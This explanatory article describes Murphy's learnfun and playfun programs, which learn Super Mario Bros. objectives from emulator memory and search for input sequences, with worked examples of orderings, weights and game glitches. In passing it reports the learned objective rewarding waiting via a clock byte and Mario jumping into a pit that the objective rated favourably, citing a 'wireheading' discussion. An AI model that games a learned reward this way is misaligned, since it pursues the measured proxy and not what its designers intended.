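# Learning game objectives from emulator memory and searching for input sequences that exploit them

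## What does an emulator let a program see and do?

An emulator is a program that reproduces the hardware of a games console, so that the original game runs on an ordinary computer. Because the emulated console exists only as data, another program can read every byte of the running game's memory and supply the button presses. It can also save a copy of the whole machine's state, then later restore it and continue from there.

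The computer scientist Tom Murphy VII used that access to make a computer play games it had no built-in knowledge of. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes two programs. The first, learnfun, uses a short recording of a person playing to work out which changes in memory count as progress. The second, playfun, searches for button presses that produce more of those changes. The results included exploiting glitches, which are behaviours the game's makers did not intend. The paper appeared on 1 April in the proceedings of a joke conference, with a notice that the work was "100% real".

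Murphy worked with the Nintendo Entertainment System (NES), Nintendo's home console of the 1980s. It has an 8-bit processor running at 1.79 MHz and 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory (RAM), plus some special memory for graphics. A byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. The controller has eight buttons (Up, Down, Left, Right, Select, Start, B and A), each either pressed or not, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible inputs at any moment. The console outputs 60.0988 frames, or screen updates, per second. Games usually read the controller once per frame. The hardware lets them read it more often, but Murphy's programs supply one input byte per frame.

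The emulator takes one input per frame, so a complete record of one play is a list with one byte per frame, called an input sequence. *Submission #5523* (OttuR, 2017) contains one for Super Mario Bros. that is 4,511 frames long. It records 75 seconds of play in about as much data as two typed pages.

### Facts at fixed addresses

Every byte of memory has a number, called its address. Programmers usually write addresses in hexadecimal (base 16) with the prefix 0x, so the NES's memory runs from 0x000 to 0x7FF, and 0x75F is the byte numbered 1,887.

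A modern program typically asks the operating system for memory as it runs, so the same fact may be stored at a different address each time. NES games rarely do this. They had so little memory to manage that their programmers gave each important fact a permanent address and wrote it into the code. Super Mario Bros. shows this clearly because its whole program is available in readable form. *SuperMarioBros Disassembly*, by doppelganger and McFadden, lists the instructions with comments and a name for each address. The instruction that stores the world number when Mario takes a warp pipe is three bytes, 8C 5F 07, and the last two are the address 0x075F with its halves swapped. Every copy of that version of the game stores the world number at that address, in every play.

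| Address | Contents in Super Mario Bros. |
|---|---|
| 0x009 | Frame counter |
| 0x06D, 0x086 | Mario's horizontal position: which 256-pixel page of the level, then the place within it |
| 0x6D6 | Which warp zone is active |
| 0x75A | Lives, one fewer than the screen shows |
| 0x75C | Level (the number after the dash), one lower than the screen shows |
| 0x75F | World, one lower than the screen shows |
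| 0x760 | Internal number that the game uses to find the current area |
| 0x7DD to 0x7E2 | Score, one decimal digit per byte |

Murphy's paper puts the number of lives at 0x757, which looks like a mistake. In the disassembly, 0x757 is a flag that makes the game load a new countdown timer, and lives are at 0x75A. Data Crystal's *Super Mario Bros./RAM map*, a reference list compiled by players, also puts lives at 0x75A. Murphy and Data Crystal both call 0x760 the level, which is close enough for most purposes, but the digit on the screen comes from 0x75C. These discrepancies did not affect Murphy's results, because learnfun does not use anyone's list of addresses.

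However, the meaning of the byte at a given address can change during play. The byte at 0x058 has eleven names in the disassembly. It can hold the horizontal speed of an ordinary enemy, the vertical speed of a piranha plant or the animation counter of an explosion, depending on what currently occupies that slot.

### The Minus World

A glitch in Super Mario Bros. shows how memory, screen and level data are connected. World 1-2 ends in a hidden warp zone, a room with three pipes that lead to Worlds 4, 3 and 2. A player can slip Mario through the wall next to this room, send him down the left pipe, and arrive in a swimming level that the screen labels " -1" and players call the Minus World. The level has no way out because the pipe at its end leads back to its beginning.

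Murphy explains in a footnote that the level is really World 36, that the game has no digit to draw for 36, and that the trick leaves a 36 in the byte for the world number. The first two points are right. For the third, doppelganger (2024), in *the minus world explained v2.0*, followed the code step by step and found a longer chain of events, in which the leftover value is a 1 in a different byte.

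That byte is 0x6D6, which records the active warp zone. When it holds 0, pipes work normally. Near the end of World 1-2, an invisible object adds 1 to it, which doppelganger thinks is probably meant to stop the warp pipes from leading back to the surface. When the screen has scrolled all the way to the right, another object replaces the 1 with a 4, the correct value for this warp zone, and the words "WELCOME TO WARP ZONE!" appear. A player who comes through the wall can reach a pipe before the screen has scrolled that far, while the byte still holds 1.

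When Mario enters a pipe, the game keeps only the two lowest bits of the byte and uses them to pick a row from a table of destinations. A 4 becomes 0, and row 0 contains 4, 3, 2. The leftover 1 stays 1, and row 1 contains 36, 5, 36. Row 1 belongs to the warp zone at the end of World 4-2, which has a single pipe in the middle, leading to World 5. The game also uses the table to print the numbers above the pipes, drawing the picture tile that has each number. According to an answer on Retrocomputing Stack Exchange, tiles 0 to 9 are the digits, the next 26 are the letters of the alphabet, and tile 36 is blank. The two 36s therefore print nothing on either side of the 5, where there are no pipes.

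In World 1-2 those pipes do exist, and the left one takes Mario to World 36. The game counts worlds from zero, so it stores 35 at 0x75F. For the display, it adds one and draws tile 36 in front of the usual dash and level number. To find the level to load, the game looks 51 bytes into a 36-byte table and so reads from the next table, where the byte happens to be 1. Area 1 is the water level used for Worlds 2-2 and 7-2. The level loops endlessly because an exit pipe needs a matching world number, and the level format reserves only three bits for that number, enough for eight worlds.

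The middle pipe has a more practical effect. It takes Mario straight from World 1 to World 5, although the player is supposed to reach the end of World 4-2 first. Reaching part of a game without first completing the steps its design requires is called a sequence break.

In the Minus World, the console treats the wrong bytes as a level. A rarer and more powerful kind of glitch, arbitrary code execution, makes it run player-controlled data as program code. According to the *Super Mario Bros. 1 ACE FAQ* by the pseudonymous writer -7, the usual aim on the NES is to make the processor jump into RAM, where a player can arrange bytes into valid instructions. The hard part is finding a bug that permits the jump. Such bugs can stay hidden for decades, as did the one in Super Mario Bros. that Time Extension's *It's A Glitch That Makes Anything Possible* reported in April 2026.

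### Same start, same inputs, same play

Emulation of the NES is deterministic. If s is the complete state of the machine at some frame and a is the input byte for that frame, then the next state is f(s, a), where the hardware and the game determine the function f. A program that replays the same inputs from the same starting state therefore gets the same play, including every byte of memory. An emulator on a modern computer can also run a game much faster than the console did, or stop between frames for as long as a calculation takes.

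Games that appear random also follow this rule. When Super Mario Bros. starts, it writes the value 165 into the first of seven bytes it uses as a source of random numbers, and on every frame it changes their bits by a fixed procedure, so the "random" numbers depend on how many frames the game has run. A player who waits one frame longer before pressing Start will get different numbers, but repeating the same wait will always give the same numbers.

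The starting state needs some care because the contents of RAM on a real NES are undefined at power-on, or left over from before a reset or from the previous cartridge. Super Mario Bros. checks for this when it starts. If the six digits of the top score are all valid and 0x7FF holds 165, the code treats this as a reset and keeps the top score. Otherwise, it clears the top score as well. Murphy notes that emulators avoid the problem by filling the memory with a fixed pattern. Real consoles can also behave deterministically. Since about 2009, hobbyists have built devices that feed a prepared list of inputs into a real console's controller port, and these have played whole games to completion when the timing was exact.

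Because the emulator is deterministic, a program can repeat a play exactly. It can also return to any point where it saved a savestate, which is a stored copy of the emulated machine's complete state. From a savestate just before a difficult jump, for example, a program can try a hundred different inputs, read memory after each attempt, and keep the best resulting state. If the character dies, the program can reload the savestate and loses only the time spent on that attempt.

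People worked this way before programs did. A tool-assisted speedrun (TAS) is an input sequence that someone builds with an emulator, usually to finish a game in the fewest frames. Its author plays a short stretch, slowly or even frame by frame, returns to a savestate, tries something else and keeps the faster version. The community site TASVideos lists the number of returns for each run as "re-records". For a run of The Lost Levels, the Japanese sequel to Super Mario Bros., HappyLee (2026) lists 70,432 re-records, or about two and a half for each of the run's 27,926 frames. The run is nine frames faster than the previous best.

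Antithesis, a company that makes software-testing tools, has automated the same routine. Its 2026 account of playing the NES version of Tetris describes 32 emulators running in parallel. A control script repeatedly passes one input byte to an emulator, advances the emulator by one frame, reads chosen memory addresses and sends the values back. The program tries short runs of partly random inputs, keeps track of the game states that turned out well, and starts new runs from those. Because the game is deterministic, the program can rebuild any moment from the nearest earlier savestate and the inputs that followed it, so it takes few savestates.

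An emulator can also let a program write to memory, which would make winning trivial. According to Data Crystal, writing 2 to address 0x770 skips a whole world of Super Mario Bros. Murphy's and Antithesis's programs read memory but act on the game only through button presses, so their output is an ordinary input sequence.

### Which bytes, and which buttons

To "keep the best state", a program needs an objective function, which is a rule that ranks two game states or assigns a number to a state. The number that a search or learning program tries to maximize is its reward, whether a person wrote the formula or a program derived it from the game's memory. On the NES, either kind of formula usually depends on a few bytes, which a person or a program has to choose.

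Finding the bytes that measure progress is harder than the table of addresses above suggests. Most of the 2,048 bytes in Super Mario Bros. have little to do with it. A block of 256 describes the moving objects to be drawn, another 416 hold the terrain around Mario, and many of the rest hold timers and sound data. Searching for bytes that increase is unreliable, because the frame counter at 0x009 keeps increasing while Mario stands still, and the byte at 0x086, half of his horizontal position, falls from 255 to 0 whenever he crosses a page boundary while running right.

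A program can have the right address and still misread the value stored there. The engineers at Antithesis knew which two bytes of Tetris hold the number of cleared lines, and their program read both as decimal digits, four bits to a digit. This worked for 1,599 lines. But the game stores the hundreds as a plain binary number, so at line 1,600 that byte went from 15 to 16, which is 0x10 in hexadecimal. The program read this as ten hundreds, so the total appeared to fall from 1,599 to 1,000. The search got stuck at level 160 for hours at a time, and the engineer in charge suspected a glitch in the game until he printed out the values.

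Choosing the buttons is a separate difficulty, because 256 possible inputs per frame give 256^n input sequences of n frames. For ten frames, a sixth of a second, that is about 1.2 × 10^24 sequences, and a computer testing a billion of them per second would need about 38 million years. A full second of play allows about 3 × 10^144. Many of the 256 inputs are pointless, such as Left and Right together, but even ten sensible combinations per frame leave 10^60 sequences for the same second. A search can try only a tiny fraction of these, so it has to rely on the objective function to choose which partial sequences to continue.

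## How can a program work out what winning means from memory bytes?

The simplest way to get an objective function is for a person to write one, as was done for BisqBot, an older program that played Super Mario Bros. Its author had to specify that moving right, picking up power-ups and taking warp pipes are good, and that dying is bad, as Patashu explained to other TASVideos users in *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*.

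Someone has to do that work again for each new game. Learnfun replaces it with a demonstration, a recording of a person's inputs. The program replays the inputs, copies the whole memory at every frame, and looks for values that rise as the person plays. It ignores the picture and the sound. Murphy wrote in his August 2013 instructions, reproduced on the software index ecosyste.ms, that he usually recorded a few thousand frames, or about a minute, and tried to keep the play simple.

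Learnfun rests on the assumption that winning always means some value goes up. Murphy's examples are Mario's position in the level, the score, the number of lives, and the world and level numbers. But a single byte often isn't enough to show progress. The level number rises from 1 to 4 during World 1 and drops back to 1 when World 2 begins, so a program that tracked only that byte would count the start of World 2 as a setback.

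### Comparing two memories

Learnfun handles this with a lexicographic ordering, which compares two lists the way a dictionary compares two words. The first items determine the order, and later items matter only if the earlier ones are equal. Under the ordering (world, level), World 2-1 ranks above World 1-4 because its world number is higher, even though its level number is lower.

In the paper's terms, a memory is the full set of byte values at one frame. An ordering L is a list of addresses L1, L2, ..., Lk, with the most important first. Two memories are equal under L if they hold the same value at every address in the list. Otherwise, the greater memory is the one with the larger value at the first address in the list where they differ.

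The same method works for numbers that span more than one byte. The second byte of Mario's horizontal position drops to 0 at every page boundary, but the pair (0x06D, 0x086) keeps rising as he runs right. The digits of the score also form an ordering, with the most significant digit first. The addresses can be unrelated, so (world, lives, low byte of score) is also a possible ordering.

Learnfun looks for orderings that are valid, tight and maximal. An ordering is valid for a recording if no memory in the recording is smaller than the one before it. This condition alone is very weak. Even an ordering with no addresses is valid, because all memories are equal under it.

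An ordering is tight if, for every address in it, there is at least one pair of consecutive memories where the value at that address rises and the values at all earlier addresses stay the same. A tight valid ordering is maximal if adding any other address to the end would break tightness or validity. Tightness excludes bytes that never change. Without it, those bytes would fit anywhere in any ordering, and a maximal ordering would have to include them all.

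### Building an ordering one address at a time

The program starts with an empty ordering and repeats four steps:

1. Find every pair of consecutive memories that are still equal under the ordering so far.
2. Among the addresses not yet in the ordering, keep those whose value never falls across any of these pairs.
3. From what remains, keep the addresses whose value rises across at least one of the pairs.
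4. Choose one of these candidates at random and add it to the end. If there are none, stop.

If two memory snapshots differ at one address, the addresses after it in the ordering don't affect how the snapshots compare. Values at those later addresses can therefore fall, so (world, level) can be a valid ordering even though the level number sometimes drops.

Suppose that a recording has five memories and that only four bytes ever change:

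| Memory | World | Level | x | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 40 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 30 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

At the start, all four pairs of consecutive memories are equal. The level falls between memories 4 and 5, and x falls twice, so neither can come first. World and clock are the two candidates because they never fall and each rises at least once.

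If the program chooses world, this separates memory 4 from memory 5 and leaves the other three pairs equal. Level fell only between memories 4 and 5, which world now separates, and it rises between memories 2 and 3, so it becomes a candidate. The program still excludes x because x falls from 40 to 5 between memories 2 and 3. Adding level separates memories 2 and 3. The pairs that remain equal are 1 and 2, where x rises from 10 to 40, and 3 and 4, where x rises from 5 to 30. Adding x separates both pairs, and the program stops. The result, (world, level, x), is close to what a person would write by hand for a game about running to the right.

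However, the clock was a candidate at every step. If the program chooses it first, the clock separates all four pairs, so the program adds no other addresses. The resulting ordering contains only the clock, and it is valid, tight and maximal. It ranks any later state above any earlier one, so a player can improve by waiting. Choosing the clock at the second or third step gives (world, clock) or (world, level, clock). If the program picks between its two candidates with equal probability each time, it arrives at (world, level, x) in only one of eight attempts on average.

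The frame counter in Super Mario Bros. could not come first in an ordering for a long recording, because it drops from 255 to 0 every 256 frames. Even so, Murphy reports that frame counters and the byte that tracks the position in the music affect the learned objectives, so that waiting usually counts as a small improvement.

### Why one ordering is not enough

Murphy ran the algorithm on about 4,000 frames of Super Mario Bros. and printed one of the resulting orderings, which has 43 addresses. It never falls during the recording, as the definition requires, but for long stretches it ranks all the memories equally, so it could not guide a search there. It rises most smoothly between levels, when the game ignores the controller and timers are probably counting.

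Comparing the 43 addresses with the disassembly shows that they include neither byte of Mario's horizontal position and no digit of his score. A valid ordering allows no exceptions, so a single step backwards to get around an obstacle excludes Mario's position, unless a byte earlier in the ordering rises on the same frame. The number of lives is 32nd in the list, so it matters only when two memory states match at all 31 earlier addresses.

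Murphy also noticed that every ordering he learned from the whole recording seemed to rise on the same frames, even though the orderings used different addresses. He had no explanation, but suggested that they might be different arrangements of bytes that all change together. The definitions guarantee that maximal orderings rise on the same frames. Suppose A and B are both maximal, and B separates some pair of memories that A leaves equal. Some address in B is then the first to change across any of the pairs that A leaves equal. B's earlier addresses are equal across all of those pairs, so this address cannot fall across any of them, or B would not be valid. It is not in A, because A's addresses do not change across those pairs. The program could therefore have added it to the end of A, so A was not maximal.

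All the orderings for a whole recording therefore agree on the events in it and can differ only on events it doesn't contain. In the example, the clock and (world, level, x) both rank the five memories in the order 1 to 5. If Mario had walked back from 40 to 20 after memory 2, that would have been an improvement by the clock but a loss by (world, level, x), and nothing in the recording shows which ordering is right.

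Learnfun gets more varied orderings by running the algorithm on different slices of the recording. First, it discards everything before the player's first button press, when memory may hold leftovers or values that the game uses only while setting itself up. It then generates:

- 50 orderings from the whole of what remains
- 3 orderings from each tenth of it
- further orderings from every 100th, every 250th and every 1,000th memory, with starting points from frame 0 to frame 9

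A tenth of a 4,000-frame recording lasts less than seven seconds, which is short enough for Mario to run right without turning back. It may also fall within a part of the game that has its own goals, such as a swimming level. Slices made of widely spaced memory snapshots are meant to find values that grow slowly. If Mario steps back for half a second, the whole detour can fall between two sampled frames, so it doesn't rule out his position as a measure of progress.

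In Murphy's graphs, most of the orderings from tenths rise most of the time, but many drop back to zero around frame 3,100, when Mario reaches World 1-2. Orderings from every 100th memory rise well over the whole recording but are very noisy from one frame to the next. Murphy thought these were the best, based on his intuition about what a good objective function looks like. He chose the numbers of orderings and the spacings by looking at graphs, and did not adjust them after seeing the program play. He says they may be "really bad choices", and the paper has no measurements of how much each kind of slice contributes.

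### Giving each ordering a weight

An ordering that is valid for one slice of the recording may fall repeatedly in the rest. Learnfun therefore gives each ordering a weight, which sets how much it counts when playfun, the search program, compares two game states. An ideal ordering would rise steadily from its lowest value on the first frame to its highest on the last.

To measure this, learnfun has to turn a list of bytes into one number. It collects all the different lists of values that the ordering's addresses hold during the recording and sorts them from lowest to highest. If V is the sorted list and |V| is the number of entries, the value fraction of a memory is

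VF(M) = i / |V|

where i is the position in V, counting from 0, of the first entry that is at least as great as the memory's own values. The lowest memory in the recording has a value fraction of 0, and the highest has (|V| − 1) / |V|, which is just under 1 when V is long.

The weight is the sum of the changes in value fraction from each memory to the next. Every value fraction except the first and last appears in this sum once with a plus and once with a minus, so they cancel:

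weight = VF(last memory) − VF(first memory)

If the result is negative, learnfun sets it to 0, which disables the ordering.

In the example, the program could get an ordering that contains only x from a slice with just memories 3 and 4, where x rises from 5 to 30. Over all five memories, x takes the values 10, 40, 5, 30 and 5. There are four different values, 5, 10, 30 and 40, so the value fractions are counted in quarters. Those of the other two orderings are in fifths:

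| Ordering | Memory 1 | Memory 2 | Memory 3 | Memory 4 | Memory 5 | Last minus first | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (world, level, x) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (clock) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| (x) | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |

The weighting removes x alone, which is reasonable because a low x in World 2 is better than a high x in World 1. But it gives the clock the same weight as (world, level, x). This will happen in any recording, because all the orderings learned from the whole recording separate the same pairs of memories. They therefore have the same number of different values, start at 0 and end at the same maximum, so the 50 orderings of this kind get identical weights regardless of how useful they are. The weights can only distinguish between orderings that came from slices.

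The weight also doesn't measure how steadily an ordering rises, because it depends only on the two ends of the recording. An ordering that swings up and down can still get a weight close to 1 if it starts at its lowest value and ends at its highest. Murphy suggests instead measuring how far an ordering departs from a steady rise. That might remove some noisy orderings, but it would favor a clock even more, because a clock rises more steadily than anything else in memory.

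Patashu proposed a different correction, gradually reducing the weight of any value that goes up whatever the player does. A program could find these values by trying different inputs from one savestate and seeing which bytes rise every time. But Patashu also noted that such a counter might stop while the character is dying, which would make it a useful sign of danger. The demonstration may contain few deaths or none, so learnfun might have no examples of the counter stopping.

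Researchers who train robots from demonstrations also have trouble separating progress from the passage of time. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes methods that learn a reward from the order of events in successful demonstrations, and notes that they often assume later states are closer to completing the task. For example, *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a model to estimate the time between two frames of an expert's video, and derives a reward from these estimates. Another survey, *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026), covers methods that teach the model to lower its score after a setback. Some reverse parts of a recording, while others add simulated attempts that include failures and recoveries. Learnfun does not use failures this way. If a player's mistake makes a byte's value fall, the algorithm becomes less likely to include that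 byte at all.

### The weighting bug

While writing the paper, Murphy discovered that his program had been calculating the weights incorrectly. The sum started one step too early, with a nonexistent memory before the first one, whose value fraction the code treated as 0. Every weight therefore equaled the last value fraction instead of the last minus the first. An ordering that started at 0.9 and sank to 0.3 should have had a weight of 0, but the program gave it 0.3. Because value fractions are never negative, the weights were never negative, so the rule for disabling bad orderings had no effect.

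The bug did not affect the 50 orderings from the whole recording, because a valid ordering of the whole recording always starts at 0. It gave extra weight only to orderings from slices, and the most to those that started high. Murphy considers orderings that start high and steadily decrease to be the worst kind.

Murphy had been having trouble with World 1-2. Partway through the level, a ledge with four coins leads to a dead end, while the way forward is below, where the enemies are. Coins add to the score, so Mario would jump up to collect them and then keep jumping against the wall until time ran out. Murphy spent about six weekends and thousands of processor hours on the level. He added a new stage to the search because of the ledge, but it did not help. Some earlier versions had passed the ledge, probably by luck. In the last run before he found the bug, he set playfun to search more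 widely than usual. It used about a thousand processor hours to reach the ledge, run out of time, lose all its lives, start the game again and return to the same ledge.

After the correction, Mario jumped up for the coins, came back down almost immediately and finished the level on his first try. When the paper appeared, Murphy had run the corrected program only about three times, and it had completed World 1-2 each time. Three runs of the game he used for development are not much evidence, and he did not publish a comparison in which only the weights differed. But the improvement was sudden and followed a long period in which changes to the search had achieved little at this spot. Murphy concluded that a simpler search might be good enough and that he needed to work more on how orderings were generated and weighted.

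It is unclear exactly how the new weights got Mario off the ledge. Murphy had not checked whether every ordering included the score, because he did not want to be tempted to adapt learnfun to one game.

The corrected objectives still differed from what a player would want. As soon as Mario reached World 1-3, he jumped into the first pit. Murphy thought this was because going back one screen was only a small loss and the objective function did not include lives. The ordering he printed does include lives, but in 32nd place, where they have very little influence. In the LessWrong discussion *Wireheading :)*, one commenter cited the jump as a move that people considered bad even though it was good according to the learned function.

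### What the orderings cannot express

Learnfun treats every byte as a number from 0 to 255 and looks only for increases. In some games, winning requires a number to go down, such as an opponent's health in The Karate Kid, and a list of rising bytes cannot include that. Other bytes hold signed numbers, with 128 to 255 standing for −128 to −1. Murphy believes that Mario's velocity is one of these. If so, the smallest speed to the left is stored as 255, and learnfun ranks it above every speed to the right.

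The value fraction also ignores the size of a change. If a byte takes the values 0, 1, 10 and 11 during the recording, the step from 1 to 10 counts as much as the step from 0 to 1. The fraction also ignores how long the byte stayed at each value, because learnfun removes duplicates before sorting. Murphy doubted that this was right, since a byte that spent most of the recording at 1 gets the same scale as one that was at 1 only briefly.

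The value fraction also stops showing how much progress the program has made once it plays past the end of the demonstration. The code gives a value fraction of 1 to any memory that is greater than all those in the sample. The example recording ends in World 2-1, so Worlds 3-1 and 8-4 would both get 1. The ordering (world, level, x) still ranks 8-4 above 3-1, which is enough to choose between the two states.

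Murphy considered doing without a demonstration. The program would start with no objectives, play at random to see which bytes it could make rise, fit orderings to the result, and repeat. He expected title screens, menus and memory initialization at the start of a game to cause problems.

To handle signed bytes and bytes whose values fall as the player progresses, he proposed generalised orderings, in which each address has its own rule for comparing values. One byte might count as better when it is higher, another when it is lower, and a third according to its signed value. Learnfun could build these orderings much as before, by testing every address under every rule.

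The risk is overfitting, which means learning accidental features of one recording that are unrelated to the game's aims. Learnfun already runs this risk. When it takes every 1,000th memory from a 4,000-frame recording, it has only about four memories to compare. Four different values in random order will be rising one time in 24, and this can happen at any of 2,048 addresses. If falling values also count, the chance doubles to one in 12. Murphy thought generalised orderings were promising, but he warned that most short sequences could then be explained "in one way or another".

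## How does the program search for button presses that make progress?

Learnfun's weighted orderings let playfun compare any two memories. The simplest way to score a move is to add up the weights of the orderings that rank the memory after the move above the memory before it. Murphy started with a crude search that used this score and watched Mario fail. He added most parts of the final program to fix particular failures, so this section follows the order in which he developed it.

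### From single frames to motifs

The first version tried all 256 possible inputs on every frame. It played each input for one frame, scored the result and restored the savestate. It then committed to the input with the highest score.

At best, Mario twitched in place. One frame of input rarely affects progress by the next frame, so the scores barely helped the program choose between inputs. Murphy says this version was fast enough to run in real time, but he also says the emulator needs about 500 microseconds per frame. At that speed, 256 trials would take 0.13 seconds, nearly eight times the length of a frame.

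The inputs also looked nothing like a person's. Players hold the jump button for 10 to 20 frames and use some combinations, such as Right and B to run, far more than others. Someone who knows the game can shorten the list of inputs by hand. Schäfer cut the list to 12 for a Super Mario Bros. clone by leaving out redundant combinations (*Comparing an A-Star and a Monte Carlo Tree Search based Agent*, 2025). Murphy wanted a method that needed no such knowledge, so he took the inputs from the demonstration. Learnfun cuts the recording into consecutive ten-frame pieces, called motifs, and weights each motif by how often it occurs.

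A 4,000-frame recording contains at most 400 different ten-frame motifs, a tiny fraction of all possible sequences of that length. Ten frames is about as fast as a person can change buttons, although Murphy admits he more or less made the number up.

The next version tried every motif instead of every single input. It worked much better than the previous version, but not much better than playing motifs at random according to their weights. Mario avoided enemies only by luck. He also couldn't get over the taller pipes, because a jump that high requires holding the button for 40 to 50 frames. That takes four or five suitable motifs in a row, and the program chose each motif without considering the next.

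Longer units of input don't always help. *Rolling Horizon Coevolutionary Planning for Two-Player Video Games* (2016) tested planners that repeated one action for several time steps, and reports that shorter repetitions gave better results in all its games. Those planners already evaluated whole sequences of actions, which may be why they didn't need long actions for the effects to show. Murphy's early versions evaluated only the move they were scoring.

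### Judging a state by what could follow

In Super Mario Bros., Mario's death is often certain well before it happens. If he is running and gets too close to a Goomba, a small walking enemy, he can't stop or jump in time. If he jumps too weakly over a pit, no button press can save him. The memory also changes little when he dies, and changes a lot only later, when the game shows the screen between lives and puts him back at a checkpoint. A program that scores only the next ten frames can therefore rate every move as good until Mario is in the pit.

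Murphy fixed this by having the program judge a state by what might follow it. After each candidate move, the program played several random continuations, each 300 to 500 frames long and built from weighted motifs. At first, it scored the new state by the worst outcome, so the state got a low score if even one continuation killed Mario.

Mario now jumped cleanly over Goombas, but he hesitated in front of medium-sized pits. A program that only avoids danger can also do well by leaving him at the start of the level until time runs out. To get Mario moving, Murphy ran a second set of random continuations and added its best result to the worst result from the first set. That worked fairly well, but Murphy came to think that using the worst result made no sense.

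The minimum is the right measure when an opponent chooses what happens next. In chess, the other player picks the reply, so it is sensible to assume a strong one. In Super Mario Bros., the program picks every button press, and from a given savestate the enemies always respond to the same inputs in the same way. A disastrous continuation does no harm if the program knows a better one and can choose it. The value of a state s is therefore the best result among the continuations c that the program knows:

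value(s) = max over c of score(s, c)

The minimum also gets more pessimistic as the program tries more continuations, because with enough random button presses Mario can die almost anywhere.

Using the maximum score causes a different problem if the program discards the continuations after scoring them. Suppose one random continuation clears a pit, and the program commits to the run-up because of it. The program then has to find the jump again by chance. If half the motifs hold the jump button and the jump needs five of them in a row, each new continuation has a 1 in 32 chance of containing those five at the right moment.

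Patashu thought the finished program could beat simple NES platform games if it were more "death-averse" and looked a bit further ahead. But Murphy's trouble with the minimum suggests that greater aversion to death could easily make Mario stop moving.

### Keeping the good futures

The solution was to store the continuations and reuse them. Playfun keeps 40 of these, called futures. Each has a target length between 50 and 800 frames, or roughly 1 to 13 seconds, and starts out as a random string of weighted motifs. The program then repeats the following round:

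1. It removes the first ten frames of every future. These become the candidates for the next move. If several futures begin identically, it adds random motifs to bring the number of candidates back to 40.
2. It plays each candidate from the current savestate. After each one, it runs what remains of every future and compares the final memory with the memory at the start of the round.
3. It gives each candidate an optimistic score, based only on the futures that ended in a gain.
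4. It gives each future a total score, adding its results after all the candidates, both gains and losses.
5. It commits to the candidate with the highest optimistic score.
6. It adjusts the weight of any motif that matches the ten frames it has just chosen.
7. It drops the 5 futures with the worst totals and replaces 7 other low-scoring ones with altered copies, or mutants, of the best future.
8. It adds motifs to the ends of the futures until they are back to their target lengths.

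Suppose that Mario is running toward a pit and the program keeps three futures instead of 40. Future A holds Right throughout, future B runs right and then makes a long jump, and future C presses nothing. A and B begin with the same ten frames, so there are only two different candidates, and the program adds a random motif that holds Left. The scores below are invented, and the optimistic score is simply the sum of the gains:

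| Next ten frames | Then A | Then B | Then C | Optimistic score | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold Right | −6 | +9 | +1 | 10 | −6 |
| Press nothing | +2 | +3 | +1 | 6 | +1 |
| Hold Left | −2 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Total for the future | −6 | +11 | +1 | | |

The program holds Right because Right has the highest optimistic score, even though Mario falls into the pit if he then follows A. If the program scored candidates by their worst result instead, it would press nothing and Mario would stand still.

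Future B has the best total, so the program keeps it and makes the mutants from it. In the next round, B's next ten frames are among the candidates. Because the emulator is deterministic, following B to the end reproduces the same jump. The program can therefore carry out a plan that lasts several seconds while committing to only a sixth of a second at a time.

By Murphy's description of the algorithm, the program can discard a good future, because it drops futures according to their totals across all candidates. This contradicts his statement that a good future is guaranteed to still be there in the next round. For example, a precisely timed jump might work after one candidate and end in a pit after the other 39. That future could have the best single result of the round but one of the worst totals, so the program would commit to the run-up and discard the jump.

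Playfun resembles a family of planners called rolling horizon evolutionary algorithms. *Population Seeding Techniques for Rolling Horizon Evolution in General Video Game Playing* (2017) describes how these planners simulate a set of action sequences, score each by the state it reaches, and improve the set by mutation and recombination. They then play the first action of the best sequence and plan again from the new state. They simulate each sequence once per generation, so a set of 40 takes 40 runs. Playfun tests every opening with every future, so 40 of each take 1,600 runs. The extra runs show which futures tend to do well after different openings.

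The program keeps adding random motifs to its futures, so it makes mutants of the best one to reduce the chance that bad additions ruin every copy. Each mutant keeps the first half of the original and gets a new second half. One time in seven, the program also swaps opposite buttons throughout the sequence: Left with Right, Up with Down, A with B, and Start with Select. This occasionally produces a very different future, which may help when Mario needs to turn around.

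The program adjusts the motif weights to try to correct for differences between the person's play and its own. For example, people hesitate before obstacles more than a computer needs to. The program raises a motif's weight if the game seems to be progressing and lowers it otherwise. It judges progress by the value fraction over a sample of the memories it has seen so far.

During development, the weight adjustment sometimes produced futures that consisted only of waiting. Waiting usually counts as a small improvement, so the motif that presses no buttons gained weight and appeared in more and more futures, until they contained nothing else. Murphy limited the weights and generated 5 of the 40 futures without using them. He thinks the weight adjustment is probably unnecessary.

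### Going back to replace a stretch of play

The search described so far never takes back a move. If it leads Mario somewhere that none of the 40 futures can get him out of, he stays stuck. Playfun therefore stops at intervals, returns to an earlier savestate, typically several hundred frames back, and tries to replace everything it has played since. It generates replacement sequences in four ways:

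- **Random:** create a new sequence of the same length.
- **Opposites:** swap opposite buttons in random stretches of the old sequence, play those stretches backwards, or do both.
- **Ablation:** remove button presses at random, which can get rid of unnecessary jumps.
- **Chop:** delete random stretches, continuing for as long as each deletion improves the result.

To compare a replacement with the original, the program gives each path a score that Murphy calls an integral. At each step, it adds the weights of the orderings that rose and subtracts the weights of those that fell. It then sums these results over all the steps. Let I_old and I_new be the integrals for the original and replacement paths.

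The program also compares the two end states directly. Let D be the total weight of the orderings that rank the new end state higher, minus the total weight of those that rank it lower. The program accepts a replacement only if it meets three conditions:

1. I_new ≥ I_old
2. I_new > 0
3. D > 0

Its score is then

score = (I_new − I_old) + D

If the old path has an integral of 30, the new path has 34, and D is 2, the replacement scores 6. If D is −1, the program rejects the replacement even though its integral is higher.

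Murphy found that the integral worked better than comparing the start and end of a path when they were hundreds of frames apart. But the integral counts every rise or fall equally, whatever its size. An ordering that rises slightly on 99 frames and falls sharply on the next contributes 98 times its weight, even if it ends lower than it began. The third condition partly guards against this because it depends only on where the two paths end.

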